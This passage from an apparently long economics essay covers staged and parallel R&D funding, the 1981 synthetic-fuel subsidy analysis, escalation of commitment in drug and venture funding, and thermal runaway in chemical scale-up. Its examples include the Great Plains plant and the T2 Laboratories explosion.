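These costs recur with every stage, while the gains from adding stages shrink. Scherer modelled a search in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success. If all the trials took place in one year, the most profitable plan for a benefit of $25,000 a year was to run 108 trials, with a 66 percent chance of at least one success. Spreading the search over two years allowed up to 174 trials and an 83 percent chance. It was also substantially more profitable, because an early success made the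 second year's trials unnecessary. Third and fourth years added little. Researchers in the model learned nothing from failures, so real projects may justify somewhat more stages.

### Several approaches at once

A funder in a hurry can test rival designs side by side. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought this suited the US Air Force best when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. Testing prototypes in parallel still counts as a stage, since the funder pays for the expensive part of the project only after seeing how they perform.

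Scherer works through an example Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. In the series plan, the Air Force builds a second or third prototype only if the earlier ones haven't revealed a good design.

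| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three in series | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two parallel prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second costs $10 million and often saves $50 million. Scherer added the series plan, which Nelson did not consider. This plan has the lowest development cost, and it is the best of these four plans as long as a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million. At $1 million a month, three parallel prototypes are best.

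The trade-off depends on how much can be learned from each test. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, point out that parallel testing requires more tests because it gives up the chance to learn from one before choosing the next. The 2001 version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* adds that parallel testing becomes less attractive when the tests are imperfect. But teams working at the same time can exchange ideas, as Scherer (1966) notes in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. A schedule can also mix the two methods by running several approaches in each period. With 60 approaches that each had a 5 percent chance, the cheapest six-period schedule ran 6 in the first period and 17 in the last, since an early success would make the large final batch unnecessary. But it cost only 3.3 percent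 less than running ten in every period.

The best-known parallel programme is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), the project's scientific leaders had four ways of making the explosive material in May 1942 and couldn't tell which was best. They recommended taking all four as far as a pilot plant, a small working version built to learn how the full-size plant will behave. In November officials cancelled the centrifuge because parts of the test model kept failing from vibration. They took the other three methods straight to full scale without pilot plants, which led to intermittent shutdowns and constant troubleshooting in the production plants.

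Trying one method at a time could have gone badly. According to Scherer, the centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, and the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, stresses another advantage of the parallel plan, which is that the project's managers could also combine methods or add new ones. Nelson's example leaves this out, since the Air Force keeps one design and drops the rest. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb went through three separation processes in turn, including thermal diffusion, which was not among the four methods of May 1942.

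The Manhattan Project is not a model for ordinary research. Its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so avoiding delay was extremely important to them, and they had more than $2 billion to spend. Lenfle also reports that RAND, the research organisation where Nelson worked, found that the benefit of adding parallel approaches fell quickly after three or four.

### Buying tests in groups

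Fixed setup costs are another reason to run tests together. Suppose the funder needs only one success, and each of two tests costs 10 and has a 40 percent chance of succeeding. Running both at once wastes 10 whenever the first would have succeeded, which costs 4 on average. If the funder runs them in turn, there is a 60 percent chance that it must pay the setup cost again. Running them together is therefore cheaper if the setup cost is more than about 6.7.

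In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) study the general problem, in which a searcher opens boxes in groups of limited size, pays a setup cost for each group, and sees all of a group's results at once. Their examples include showing several advertisements to a set of users and sending several queries to a language model. If there is no setup cost, grouping has no advantage in their model, which does not penalize delay.

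Dughmi and colleagues show that when each group of boxes has a setup cost, ranking the boxes by reservation price and grouping neighbours in the ranking can fail badly. In their example, a group holds at most two boxes and costs 10 to set up.

| Box | Reward | Fee | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 90 |
| D | 100 for certain | 91 | 9 |
| B | 9 for certain | 1 | 8 |

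Each box loses money on its own, as do the neighbouring pairs, A with D and D with B. But A and B together cost 12 and yield 18.1 on average, because they share one setup cost and B is a cheap fallback for the nine times in ten that A is empty. D would be a poor partner for A because it costs 91 to provide a fallback that is sometimes unnecessary.

Finding the best groups is NP-hard, and so is determining whether any plan is worth more than zero. But a searcher who fixes the best possible groups in advance and then applies Weitzman's rule, treating each group as one box, gets at least half the value of the best flexible plan. If every test can be repeated with fresh results, the searcher should repeat the group with the highest reservation price until a result exceeds that price.

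### When one result informs the others

Parallel approaches are a good hedge only if one can succeed when another fails. If both of Nelson's prototypes were certain to have the same result, building two would cost $100 million instead of $88 million and save no time.

Correlation between projects can be an advantage when they are done in sequence. Suppose two projects like the one at the start, each costing 100 with a 30 percent chance of returning 260, depend on the same unproven principle, so both would succeed or both would fail. Funded separately, each loses 22 on average. But a funder who uses one as a pilot, and builds the other only if the pilot succeeds, can expect to gain −22 + 0.3 × 160 = 26.

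When methods' chances of success are correlated, the result of one can also change which the funder should try next. Suppose three rival methods cost the same, would be equally valuable, and have success chances of 50, 45 and 40 percent. If they are independent, the funder should try them in that order. But suppose the first two share a principle, and failure of the first would cut the second's chance to 20 percent. If the first fails, the funder should then try the third.

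*Markovian Pandora's box* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves a version of this problem in which the boxes form chains and each result changes the odds for the next box in its chain. One example is training an algorithm, where a version saved after 200 steps gives information about the finished one. Unlike the products in Zhang's trees, an early box can be worth keeping as it is. The best plan is still to open the available box with the highest reservation price, recalculating these prices after each result. This plan also works when chains branch, but not for every network of connections.

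For less orderly correlations, Gergatsouli and Tzamos show in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) that Weitzman's rule has a better guarantee than earlier methods when the searcher minimises a price plus the search costs. A funder who can't model the correlations in detail can at least follow Weitzman's suggestion and start with the work that reveals most about the rest, other things equal.

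### What result would make us stop?

Before paying for a stage, a funder can ask what result would make it stop and how likely that result is. If the funder would otherwise go ahead, the stage is worth at most the chance of stopping multiplied by the average loss avoided. For the project with a 60 percent chance of success and the 90 percent pilot, an unfavourable result occurs 42 percent of the time and building after it would lose 62.9 on average, which gives the 26.4 in the table. If the funder would otherwise refuse the project, it can ask what result would make it go on. In the first example, that result occurs 34 percent of the time and is worth 106.5 when it does.

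Rough numbers are often enough to judge whether a review is worthwhile. If a review costs 5, including the delay, and stops one project in fifty, then to break even it has to avoid an average loss of 250 each time it stops one. That may be reasonable for a chemical plant but absurd for a small software project. It helps to write down, before the work starts, what numerical result would stop the project, because a disappointing result is easier to explain away afterwards. If the funder would go on even after that result, the stage has no chance of stopping the project and no value as a way to decide.

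## Synthetic fuel from coal, and whether funders stop after bad news

The option to stop is valuable only to a funder who will use it. In 1981, Weitzman and colleagues applied the Roberts–Weitzman rule to whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They concluded that it probably should, provided it was ready to quit. Their calculation shows how much the case for starting depended on being able to stop. The government was already starting a different kind of programme, which it closed within six years. Most evidence on whether funders do stop comes from elsewhere, especially from drug companies.

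### The 1981 calculation

The proposal was to spend $10 billion on subsidies for the first plants. A full-size plant would make 50,000 barrels a day, need a subsidy of $2 billion to $3 billion, and reveal most of what could be learned about its process. The money would therefore cover three to five plants, each using a different process. If the fuel was cheap enough, an industry making one million barrels a day would follow after about ten years.

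It wasn't obvious that the government should pay for any of this. Joskow and Pindyck, in *Synthetic Fuels*, put the cost of such fuels at about twice that of conventional energy, and asked why private firms weren't already preparing to make them if they would soon be competitive. Weitzman and colleagues answered that a company that builds the first plant bears the whole loss if the fuel proves too expensive, but if it proves cheap, every later company benefits from knowing so. Private firms will therefore build too few first plants.

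They estimated the cost of the fuel in 1980 dollars. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, a $3 billion plant adds about $9 to the cost of each barrel, while coal and operating costs add $25. They added another $10 for overruns because they thought the industry's figures described the best case. That brought the total to $44 a barrel, $14 more than imported oil at $30. The cost was very uncertain, and they judged that the programme would remove uncertainty with a standard deviation of $10 a barrel.

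The subsidy comes to about $2.54 a barrel when spread over the future industry's output, allowing for the ten-year wait. A government that had to commit at the start should therefore have gone ahead only if it expected the fuel to cost at least $2.54 a barrel less than oil. Under the Roberts–Weitzman cutoff formula, a government that could stop at any time should have started even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil.

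The estimated premium of $14 was still too high, but the industry would not exist until about 1990, and higher oil prices might have narrowed the gap by then. The fuel's own cost would probably rise too, since coal prices tend to follow oil prices. If only the coal, $12 of the fuel's $44 cost, rose in step with oil, the premium would fall to $11 as long as real oil prices grew by 1.5 percent a year. If half of the $44 rose with oil, oil prices would have to grow by 3.2 percent a year to bring the premium down to $11. Weitzman and colleagues found such growth plausible and favoured starting, but they would have spent nothing if oil prices were not going to rise at all.

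Their own reading of the past gave some reason for doubt, because estimates of the cost of synthetic fuel had stayed just above the price of oil for more than 25 years, and had even jumped when oil did. If the whole $44 followed the oil price, a higher oil price would widen the gap instead of closing it.

Starting was a gamble that would probably fail. With an expected premium of $11, the fuel had only about a 14 percent chance of ending up cheaper than oil, and with a premium of $14 the chance was 8 percent. The government also had to be ready to quit even without bad news, because the highest premium worth accepting falls in proportion to the subsidy still to be spent. If the estimate began at $10 and stayed there, the government should have stopped after spending about $900 million, less than half the subsidy for one plant.

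### How many chances to stop?

It is hard to stop after building less than half a plant. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points would be almost as good as continuous review, but calculations using their own inputs suggest otherwise. The table divides the $10 billion into equal parts, with a decision after each on whether to continue, and otherwise keeps their assumptions. The last two columns give the yearly growth in real oil prices that would have justified starting.

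| Chances to stop | Highest tolerable premium | Growth needed if only coal costs follow oil | Growth needed if half of all costs follow oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.54 | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| One, after spending the $10 billion | $3.35 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Three | about $6.40 | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Continuous review | $11 | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Weitzman and colleagues reported in a footnote that the tolerable premium was less than half as large with one stopping point. The number of stopping points was partly a choice. A government that built its three to five plants one after another would have had about that many chances to stop, plus whatever it learned during construction. If it built them all at once, it would have been close to the second row, where starting is justified only if oil prices grow much faster.

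The calculation also treats the 1990 oil price as known. Uncertainty about that price was market uncertainty in Pindyck's sense, and so a reason to wait, and it was decisive. If the real price of oil had halved to $15 instead of rising, the same assumptions would have put the premium at $18 to $23, far above any cutoff in the table.

### What the government did

Congress created the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to help private companies pay for plants. According to Hans Landsberg's *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, the plan allotted the corporation $88 billion, with slightly less than $20 billion available immediately. The law set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Meeting the first target alone would have required ten plants of a size nobody had yet built, each costing $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Landsberg thought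 learning should have been the main goal and that the targets distorted the whole effort.

Resources' *Synfuels* recounts that some people at the time wanted a programme of "information and insurance", with plants just large enough to reveal the problems. The government's research spending was also hurried. The National Academies found that the fossil-fuel programmes of 1978 to 1986 went directly from laboratory-bench experiments to large demonstrations. Those programmes skipped the cheap early stages that make stopping valuable.

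Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and companies withdrew their proposals. According to the Energy Bar Association's *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels* (1984), the corporation had made only one binding award by early 1984, a price guarantee of up to $120 million for Cool Water, a Californian plant that turned coal into gas to generate electricity. *Synfuels Corporation considers $6.8 billion in new aid to boost Great Plains* describes a unanimous vote to negotiate guarantees for four projects, and a plant in Louisiana later received a price guarantee of $620 million. But Congress cut the corporation's authority by nearly half in 1984, and President Reagan signed a bill in December 1985 that closed it the following April. It had spent about $960 million, or roughly 5 percent of its first $20 billion.

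Judged by how much it spent, the government stopped early, but it did so because the oil price fell, which it would have seen without subsidising any plants. The programme also ended more completely than it should have under the theory. Weitzman and colleagues would have shelved the work until conditions improved, and Landsberg, who thought coal would eventually compete again, warned that abolishing the corporation might be unwise.

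### A plant that worked and lost money

The largest single loss came from a different agency, the Department of Energy. In January 1982 it guaranteed a loan for Great Plains, a North Dakota plant that makes synthetic natural gas from coal. Five energy companies finished the plant in December 1984 for about $2 billion, of which $1.54 billion was borrowed and about $493 million was their own.

By then energy prices had fallen, and the companies asked for more help. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation approved up to $720 million in price guarantees. The Department of Energy refused to agree because oil and gas prices were too low for the project to pay, according to *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. On 1 August 1985 the companies withdrew from the project and defaulted on the loan.

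The plant was a technical success. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) found that it generally produced more gas than it was designed to, and that in just over three years of government control it took in $110 million more than it cost to run. The department then sold it for $85 million and a share of future revenue, after spending $1.64 billion on the guarantee.

The department was right to ignore the $1.64 billion when it decided whether to keep the plant running. It is less clear whether running it was good for the country. About 90 percent of the plant's revenue came from gas sold above the market price under 25-year contracts, so the pipeline companies that bought the gas, and probably their customers, were covering costs that sales at the market price would not have.

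The size of the government's final loss depends on whether unclaimed tax credits count as money recovered. The *DGC Fact Sheet* from Basin Electric, the buyer, says that the government has recovered more than $1.3 billion of its initial $1.5 billion. That figure includes about $754 million of tax credits that the buyer agreed not to claim. GAO had refused to count such credits when it valued the sale. Without them, the recovery is about $550 million, before adjusting for the years it took to arrive.

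The loan guarantee also let the five companies abandon a bad project, as they should under the theory, while leaving most of the loss to the public. A builder in that position has good reason to start projects that taxpayers would turn down.

### Public programmes that are hard to end

Synthetic fuel is one of six American programmes that *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines case by case. The others include a supersonic airliner, a breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, and solar cells. In the interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Michaud asked about the book's finding that only one of the six, NASA's communications satellite, had been worth its cost. Cohen agreed that the satellite had paid off handsomely, and blamed much of the trouble on politicians wanting quick results from work that needs long planning.

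The government would be at fault if it kept paying for programmes after their prospects had turned bad. One success in six doesn't by itself show that it did, just as venture capitalists' many losses don't show that they stopped too late. The six programmes also aren't a random sample, because two economists picked them for study. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that subsidised energy projects always risk being funded for too long, because the jobs and contracts they create can make them politically impossible to cancel. It gives Clinch River as an example, although Congress did eventually end that project in 1983.

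Demonstration plants can still be worth funding. Hart (2017), in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, calls for a larger and more varied set of them in clean energy. A varied set also makes stopping easier, since cancelling one plant doesn't end the programme.

### Drug companies with only one drug

Drug trials give better evidence because outsiders can see both the decision to continue and what happened next. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with young ones that had no product on the market and only one or two drugs in development.

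They expected managers of the young companies to go on too long, because ending the only project may end the company, or at least make the managers' special knowledge useless. In their model, a manager starts a Phase II trial if

pX − I + b ≥ A,

where p is the chance of success, X is what success is worth, I is the cost of the trial, A is what the drug would fetch without it, and b is whatever the manager personally gains from keeping the project alive. Shareholders would leave out b. Suppose X is 100, I is 20 and A is zero. Shareholders would want at least a 20 percent chance of success, but if b is 10, the manager will go ahead at 10 percent, where the shareholders lose 10 on average.

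| | Established companies | Young companies | Young companies with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs that moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Young companies dropped fewer drugs after Phase I than large companies did, although they should have dropped more if their drugs were simply worse. Large companies may run better trials because they have more practice, which could help explain the gap in Phase II. But that doesn't explain why young companies with plenty of cash did so much worse than young companies without it.

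The last column covers only 31 Phase II trials, one of which led to Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average cost of $23.5 million for a Phase II trial. At that cost, the cash-rich companies would have spent about $730 million for each drug that reached Phase III, compared with $67 million at established companies.

There is a more innocent explanation for some of this. An established company has other drugs waiting for the same staff and money, so it gives up more by continuing with a weak one. A young company gives up less, so it should set a somewhat lower bar for continuing. Companies with large reserves may also differ in ways the data don't show. Because simple comparisons can mislead, *A Breath of Fresh Air* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2009) uses a structural model of more than 3,000 drug projects to compare the two kinds of company, controlling for the scale and scope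 of their research. Still, low opportunity costs alone can't easily explain one success in 31.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976, business students chose which of a company's two divisions would get research money and then learned how it had done. When it had done badly, they gave it more money than students who had taken over someone else's choice. Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect. The task also has no clearly correct answer, since a struggling division may be the one that most needs research.

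Escalation can also happen without anyone trying to justify an old decision. *Stage-Gate Escalation* describes a case at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. The company required projects to pass a review, called a gate, before each new stage, so that its early commitments stayed small. Early on, too little was known about the market for anyone to disprove a project's business case. Later the information was available, but staff were concentrating on finishing the phone and did not update the case. When they did lower a forecast, the organisation gave the project more attention, which seems to have made cancellation less likely.

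Sony Ericsson held its reviews, but the completed stages did little to inform them. A company in this position should doubt its σ, the measure of how much it will learn from a project. If nobody updates the forecast, the estimate μ doesn't change, and the project passes each gate on its original numbers.

### Arrangements that make stopping easier

The simplest remedy is to keep the manager from controlling the money for the next stage. In Guedj and Scharfstein's data, young companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than established ones to start Phase II. They had to persuade outside investors to pay for the trial, and investors have no reason to count the manager's b. Scarce cash didn't remove the problem, since these companies still had somewhat worse results than established ones, but most of the difference came from young companies that could pay for their own trials.

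Venture capitalists use this method deliberately. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes that their contracts commonly release money in stages, at milestones such as a prototype, and let them end the project if the news is bad. But in 2007 the management scholar Isin Guler reported that American venture capital firms became less likely to drop a company the more rounds they had taken part in, even when its prospects had worsened. A new investor in each round would help, because they would have no earlier decision to defend.

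Larger firms can't rely on running out of money to stop weak projects. *Firm-level effects of staged investments in innovation* (2020), which covers 2,790 German firms, finds that staging has different effects in rich and poor firms. Its explanation is that plentiful resources make managers overoptimistic and give them more freedom to keep money in weak projects. That fits the pattern among the cancer drugs, although neither study assigned firms their cash at random.

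Some firms do drop projects during development. Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that these firms run more projects at once, make their funding decisions in sequence, employ managers for the whole portfolio, and reward staff for abandoning weak projects efficiently. The comparison can't show which of these practices causes the others. A firm with many projects may find it easier to drop one, or a firm that is good at dropping projects may be able to fund more. One reason managers continue weak projects is that they lose personally when a project ends, and of these practices only the rewards reduce that loss.

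Great Plains illustrates the case for a second opinion. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, whose job was to get fuel produced, approved the extra guarantees. The Department of Energy looked at the same plant and prices, and refused. This is only one case, and the department already had a $1.54 billion guarantee at stake, which might as easily have led it to agree.

### What a doubtful power to stop is worth

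In the two-stage example at the beginning, the project was worth +3 to a funder who would stop after a bad first result and −2 to one who had to finish. If the funder will in fact stop only with probability q, the project is worth

−2 + 5q.

The synthetic fuel programme breaks even when q is 40 percent, so even a funder who might well keep paying after bad news could still start it. The drug programme valued earlier has a smaller margin. It was worth $7.8 million to a company that would stop after a failed trial and −$56 million to one that would pay for every phase regardless. A one-in-eight chance that the company would keep paying is enough to make the programme worthless.

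The case for starting the synthetic fuel programme was at least as fragile. Suppose the expected premium had been $8 a barrel, well below the $11 cutoff. With continuous review, starting the programme would have been worth about $0.5 billion. If the government had been bound to spend the whole $10 billion before deciding whether to build the industry, it would have lost $5.3 billion on average. A one-in-twelve chance of being bound in this way would have cancelled the gain. At a premium of $10, starting was worth only about $50 million even with continuous review, and a chance of less than 1 percent would have cancelled that.

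Failing to stop after bad news does the most damage in projects that the all-or-nothing rule rejects and the Roberts–Weitzman rule accepts. A funder who adopts the Roberts–Weitzman rule but lacks the discipline to stop may therefore do worse than one who uses the all-or-nothing rule. In 1981, a government that doubted it could stop partway through should have used the all-or-nothing cutoff of $3.35 instead of the $11 one, and with a premium of $8 it should not have started.

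## Why a large chemical reactor can fail where a small one was safe

A funder who is ready to stop still needs an early stage that reveals the danger. In chemical manufacturing, a small stage can miss it, because a mixture that stays cool in a flask can heat itself out of control in a tank. Simple physics shows roughly when this heating starts to run away, and explains why a good test for the danger can be even smaller than the flask.

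### From flask to plant

A new process usually starts in glassware that holds about a litre, which chemists use to find out whether the reaction works and how much product it yields. The company may then build a small unit to test one part of the process, and after that a pilot plant that joins the main steps. A pilot plant can show how the steps affect one another, which materials corrode and what the waste contains. Only the commercial plant shows how full-size equipment behaves over months of operation.

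Companies often skip the stages between the laboratory and the commercial plant. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study by Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), reports that even a small integrated pilot plant is expensive, so engineers ask for one only if they can't get the design information any other way. Some companies avoid big jumps in scale on principle, while others will go straight from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant and build a pilot only as a last resort.

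### Heat grows faster than the wall

Most industrial reactions give off heat, and much of it has to leave through the wall of the vessel. A reactor ten times as long, wide and tall holds 1,000 times as much mixture and produces 1,000 times as much heat, but its wall has only 100 times the area. Each square metre of wall must therefore carry ten times as much heat. With the same wall material and stirring, the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant must then be ten times as large.

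Reactions also speed up as they warm. Under the Arrhenius equation, the heat that each litre produces per second is proportional to

exp(−E/RT),

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and E is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the reaction is to temperature. If E is 100 kilojoules per mole, warming the mixture from 400 to 410 K doubles the heat output. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, gives a general rule of two to three times for every 10 K. Cooling grows only in proportion to the gap between the mixture and the coolant. If heat production gets ahead, the mixture warms, which puts production further ahead. The result is a thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it.

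The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when this happens. Binous and Higgins (2012), in *The Semenov Model*, describe the steady state as the temperature at which heat production equals heat loss:

V·q(T) = U·A·(T − T₀).

Here V is the volume of the mixture, q(T) is the heat produced per litre, A is the area of the wall, T₀ is the coolant temperature, and U is the heat that crosses each unit of wall area per degree of temperature difference.

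A steady state is safe only if a small rise in temperature increases cooling by more than it increases heat production. A rise of one degree increases production by a fraction E/RT² and cooling by a fraction 1/(T − T₀). The reactor is therefore stable only if

T − T₀ < RT²/E.

For E = 100 kilojoules per mole and a mixture at 400 K, the right side is about 13 K. If the coolant has to be more than 13 K colder than the mixture, a small disturbance can start a runaway.

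Suppose a one-litre flask at 400 K needs coolant only 1 K colder. The table shows what happens when a company enlarges it without changing its shape, its temperature or the heat its wall can carry per degree.

| Volume | Length compared with the flask | Gap needed between mixture and coolant | Extra cooling if the mixture warms by 1 K | Extra heat if the mixture warms by 1 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
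| 1 litre | 1 | 1 K | 100% | 8% |
| 1,000 litres | 10 | 10 K | 10% | 8% |
| 8,000 litres | 20 | 20 K | 5% | 8% |

The reactor is stable only up to about 2,350 litres, so the 1,000-litre pilot is stable and the 8,000-litre plant isn't. An engineer who knew E and noticed that the pilot needed coolant 10 K colder than the mixture could predict the failure before anyone built the plant. An engineer who checked only whether the pilot had stayed under control would miss the problem.

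Real plants can run beyond this limit. ESCIS describes an ordinary batch held at constant temperature as an artificial balance, which the control system maintains by constantly adjusting the heating and cooling. Safety then depends on that system never failing. Designers can also add cooling coils or feed in an ingredient slowly. The formula itself is a simplification. Novozhilov (2018) notes that in the basic theory only the balance between the reaction's self-acceleration and the heat loss sets the critical point, so the theory leaves out the slowing of the reaction as the ingredients run out. It also assumes one temperature throughout the vessel. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference, that assumption suits a stirred reactor but not a solid or viscous mass, whose middle may be much hotter than its edge.

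### How hot, and how soon

If cooling stops entirely, all the heat stays in the mixture. The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would then warm. It equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. ESCIS gives 100 kilojoules per kilogram as typical of an intended reaction, which means a rise of about 50 K. A violent decomposition might release 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram, enough for a rise of 1,000 K. The adiabatic rise is the same for a spoonful as for a tankful, but a spoonful loses its heat before it warms nearly that much.

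Engineers also want to know how much time they would have to act. The time to maximum rate is roughly RT²/E divided by the mixture's initial rate of warming. If the mixture starts warming at 1 K an hour and RT²/E is 13 K, the reaction rate peaks after about 13 hours. Starting 10 K hotter would cut this to less than 7. The first 10 K of warming takes about half the available time, so there is a long period in which somebody could act before a very short one when it is too late.

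ESCIS describes a case in which workers had to leave 2,600 kilograms of a molten product in a heated vessel over a weekend, without stirring. They knew that the product would degrade by about 1 percent a day at 90 °C, and accepted the loss. On Sunday evening the vessel burst and its cover went through the roof. The 1 percent figure came from a laboratory sample kept at a constant temperature, but a large unstirred mass keeps nearly all the heat it produces. ESCIS doesn't give the energy of the decomposition. If it was 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram, degrading by 1 percent a day would have warmed the melt by 10 K on the first day. If the reaction also doubled in speed with every 10 K, it would have peaked after about 35 hours, which is not far from when the vessel burst.

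### Mixing, impurities and recycled material

A flask is easy to stir, and a chemist can see whether its contents are mixing, but in a large vessel layers can form out of sight. ESCIS also describes a reactor whose stirrer had accidentally been moved to its highest position, above the liquid at the start of a batch. One ingredient floated on the other without reacting. The thermometer was in the cold lower layer, so the control system turned the steam heating fully on. As the level rose, the liquid reached the stirrer, which mixed ingredients that should have reacted bit by bit. The reaction heated the mixture to between 170 and 200 °C, where it began to decompose, and the pressure ruptured the cover.

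Impurity levels depend on how long a process runs as well as on its size. Many plants return unused ingredients or solvent to the start of the process, and by-products return with them. Suppose each pass adds 0.1 percent of an impurity, and 99 percent of the impurity present returns with the recycled material. The level climbs towards 10 percent, but after ten passes it is still below 1 percent. A chemist who uses fresh solvent every time will never see more than 0.1 percent. Merrow and colleagues found that impurities were a particular problem in processes with catalysts or extensive recycling, where the build-up can corrode equipment.

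### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. Its two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had worked in the chemical industry but never with reactive processes. Between 2000 and 2001 the chemist made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, working mainly from old patents. He never saw a violent reaction, and the reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling.

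T2 then bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor, which holds about 9,300 litres. If the two vessels had the same shape, the large one had about one twenty-first as much wall area per litre. In January 2004 the first full-scale batch gave off unexpected heat in its opening step, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction ran out of control in the fifth batch, and the tenth also became hotter than expected. T2 had changed the recipe each time, so it couldn't isolate the cause. After the eleventh batch it told its investors that the plant had started up successfully.

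These batches served as the informative stage that T2 had skipped, but T2 ran them only after paying for the plant. The company treated their bad results as an operating problem. In July 2005 it made the batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of a new hazard analysis. In *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive tells firms to reconsider heat removal whenever they increase the quantities in a process, as well as when they move out of the laboratory.

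On 19 December 2007 T2 was making its 175th batch. Molten sodium was reacting with the main organic ingredient in a solvent called diglyme. The operator normally turned on the cooling at about 182 °C. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. The explosion was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds of TNT. It killed four people, including the owner who was an engineer, and injured 32, of whom 28 worked at neighbouring businesses.

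The cooling system depended on a single supply of city water, and the failure of one valve could disable it. T2 didn't do preventive maintenance, and a drain valve had already failed at least once. The reactor had a rupture disk for emergencies, a plate that bursts to let pressure out, set at 400 pounds per square inch. The engineer had sized it for the hydrogen given off in normal operation. The Board calculated that a disk set at 75 pounds would probably have prevented the disaster, because it would have opened early enough for the liquid to boil away, taking heat and ingredients with it.

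A run of 174 batches without an explosion is weak evidence that a process has no rare fault. If the cooling had a one-in-200 chance of failing badly in any batch, there was a 42 percent chance that it would not fail in 174 batches. By the end T2 was making three batches a week, and at that rate such a fault would have occurred about once every 67 weeks.

### Which smaller test would have revealed the danger?

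Loss of cooling caused the runaway, but a second reaction, between sodium and the solvent, made it so violent. That reaction starts above about 199 °C, only 22 degrees higher than the temperature of about 177 °C at which T2 normally ran the step. None of the chemist's laboratory batches exceeded 193 °C, about 6 degrees too cool to start the reaction that destroyed the plant. One of the patents that the Board lists, from 1960, contained a hint that such a reaction existed.

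The Board commissioned twelve laboratory tests of the recipe, using well-insulated cells to imitate a large vessel, which loses little heat for its size. The sodium–solvent reaction appeared in small open cells, but evaporation cooled the mixture and hid the reaction's full strength. The investigators then used a larger, 116-millilitre cell. The pressure stayed below 100 pounds per square inch when the cell was open. When they sealed it, the pressure rose at up to 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute and burst the cell.

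The sealed test used less than 50 grams of material, in a cell about a ninth the size of T2's flask. It worked because the investigators let the mixture get hotter than it should ever be in production, and stopped heat and vapour from escaping. This effectively reproduced a cooling failure in the large reactor. T2's chemist had reproduced only normal operation, and repeating his tests would not have revealed the problem with the solvent.

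A conventional pilot plant might have missed it too. The plant would probably have shown that the first step needed cooling, but it would not have been expected to reach 199 °C unless its own cooling had failed or somebody had deliberately overheated it.

In two other accidents in the Board's report, the companies did have an intermediate stage. Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, built a 10-gallon pilot plant for hydroxylamine, a chemical that can explode when concentrated. In 1999 its first full-sized batch exploded and killed five people. The danger was already in the chemical's safety data. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, ran three batches of a new product in a 30-gallon reactor, then changed the recipe and moved to 4,000 gallons. In 2004 the reaction in its first full batch went out of control and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. If the vessels had the same shape, the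 larger one had about a fifth as much wall area per litre.

These cases show that a company can run an intermediate stage without learning what it needed to know. At MFG, the pilot tested a recipe that the full plant didn't use. The cases don't show that pilot plants are useless, because investigators study the plants that blow up, not those where a pilot prevented an explosion.

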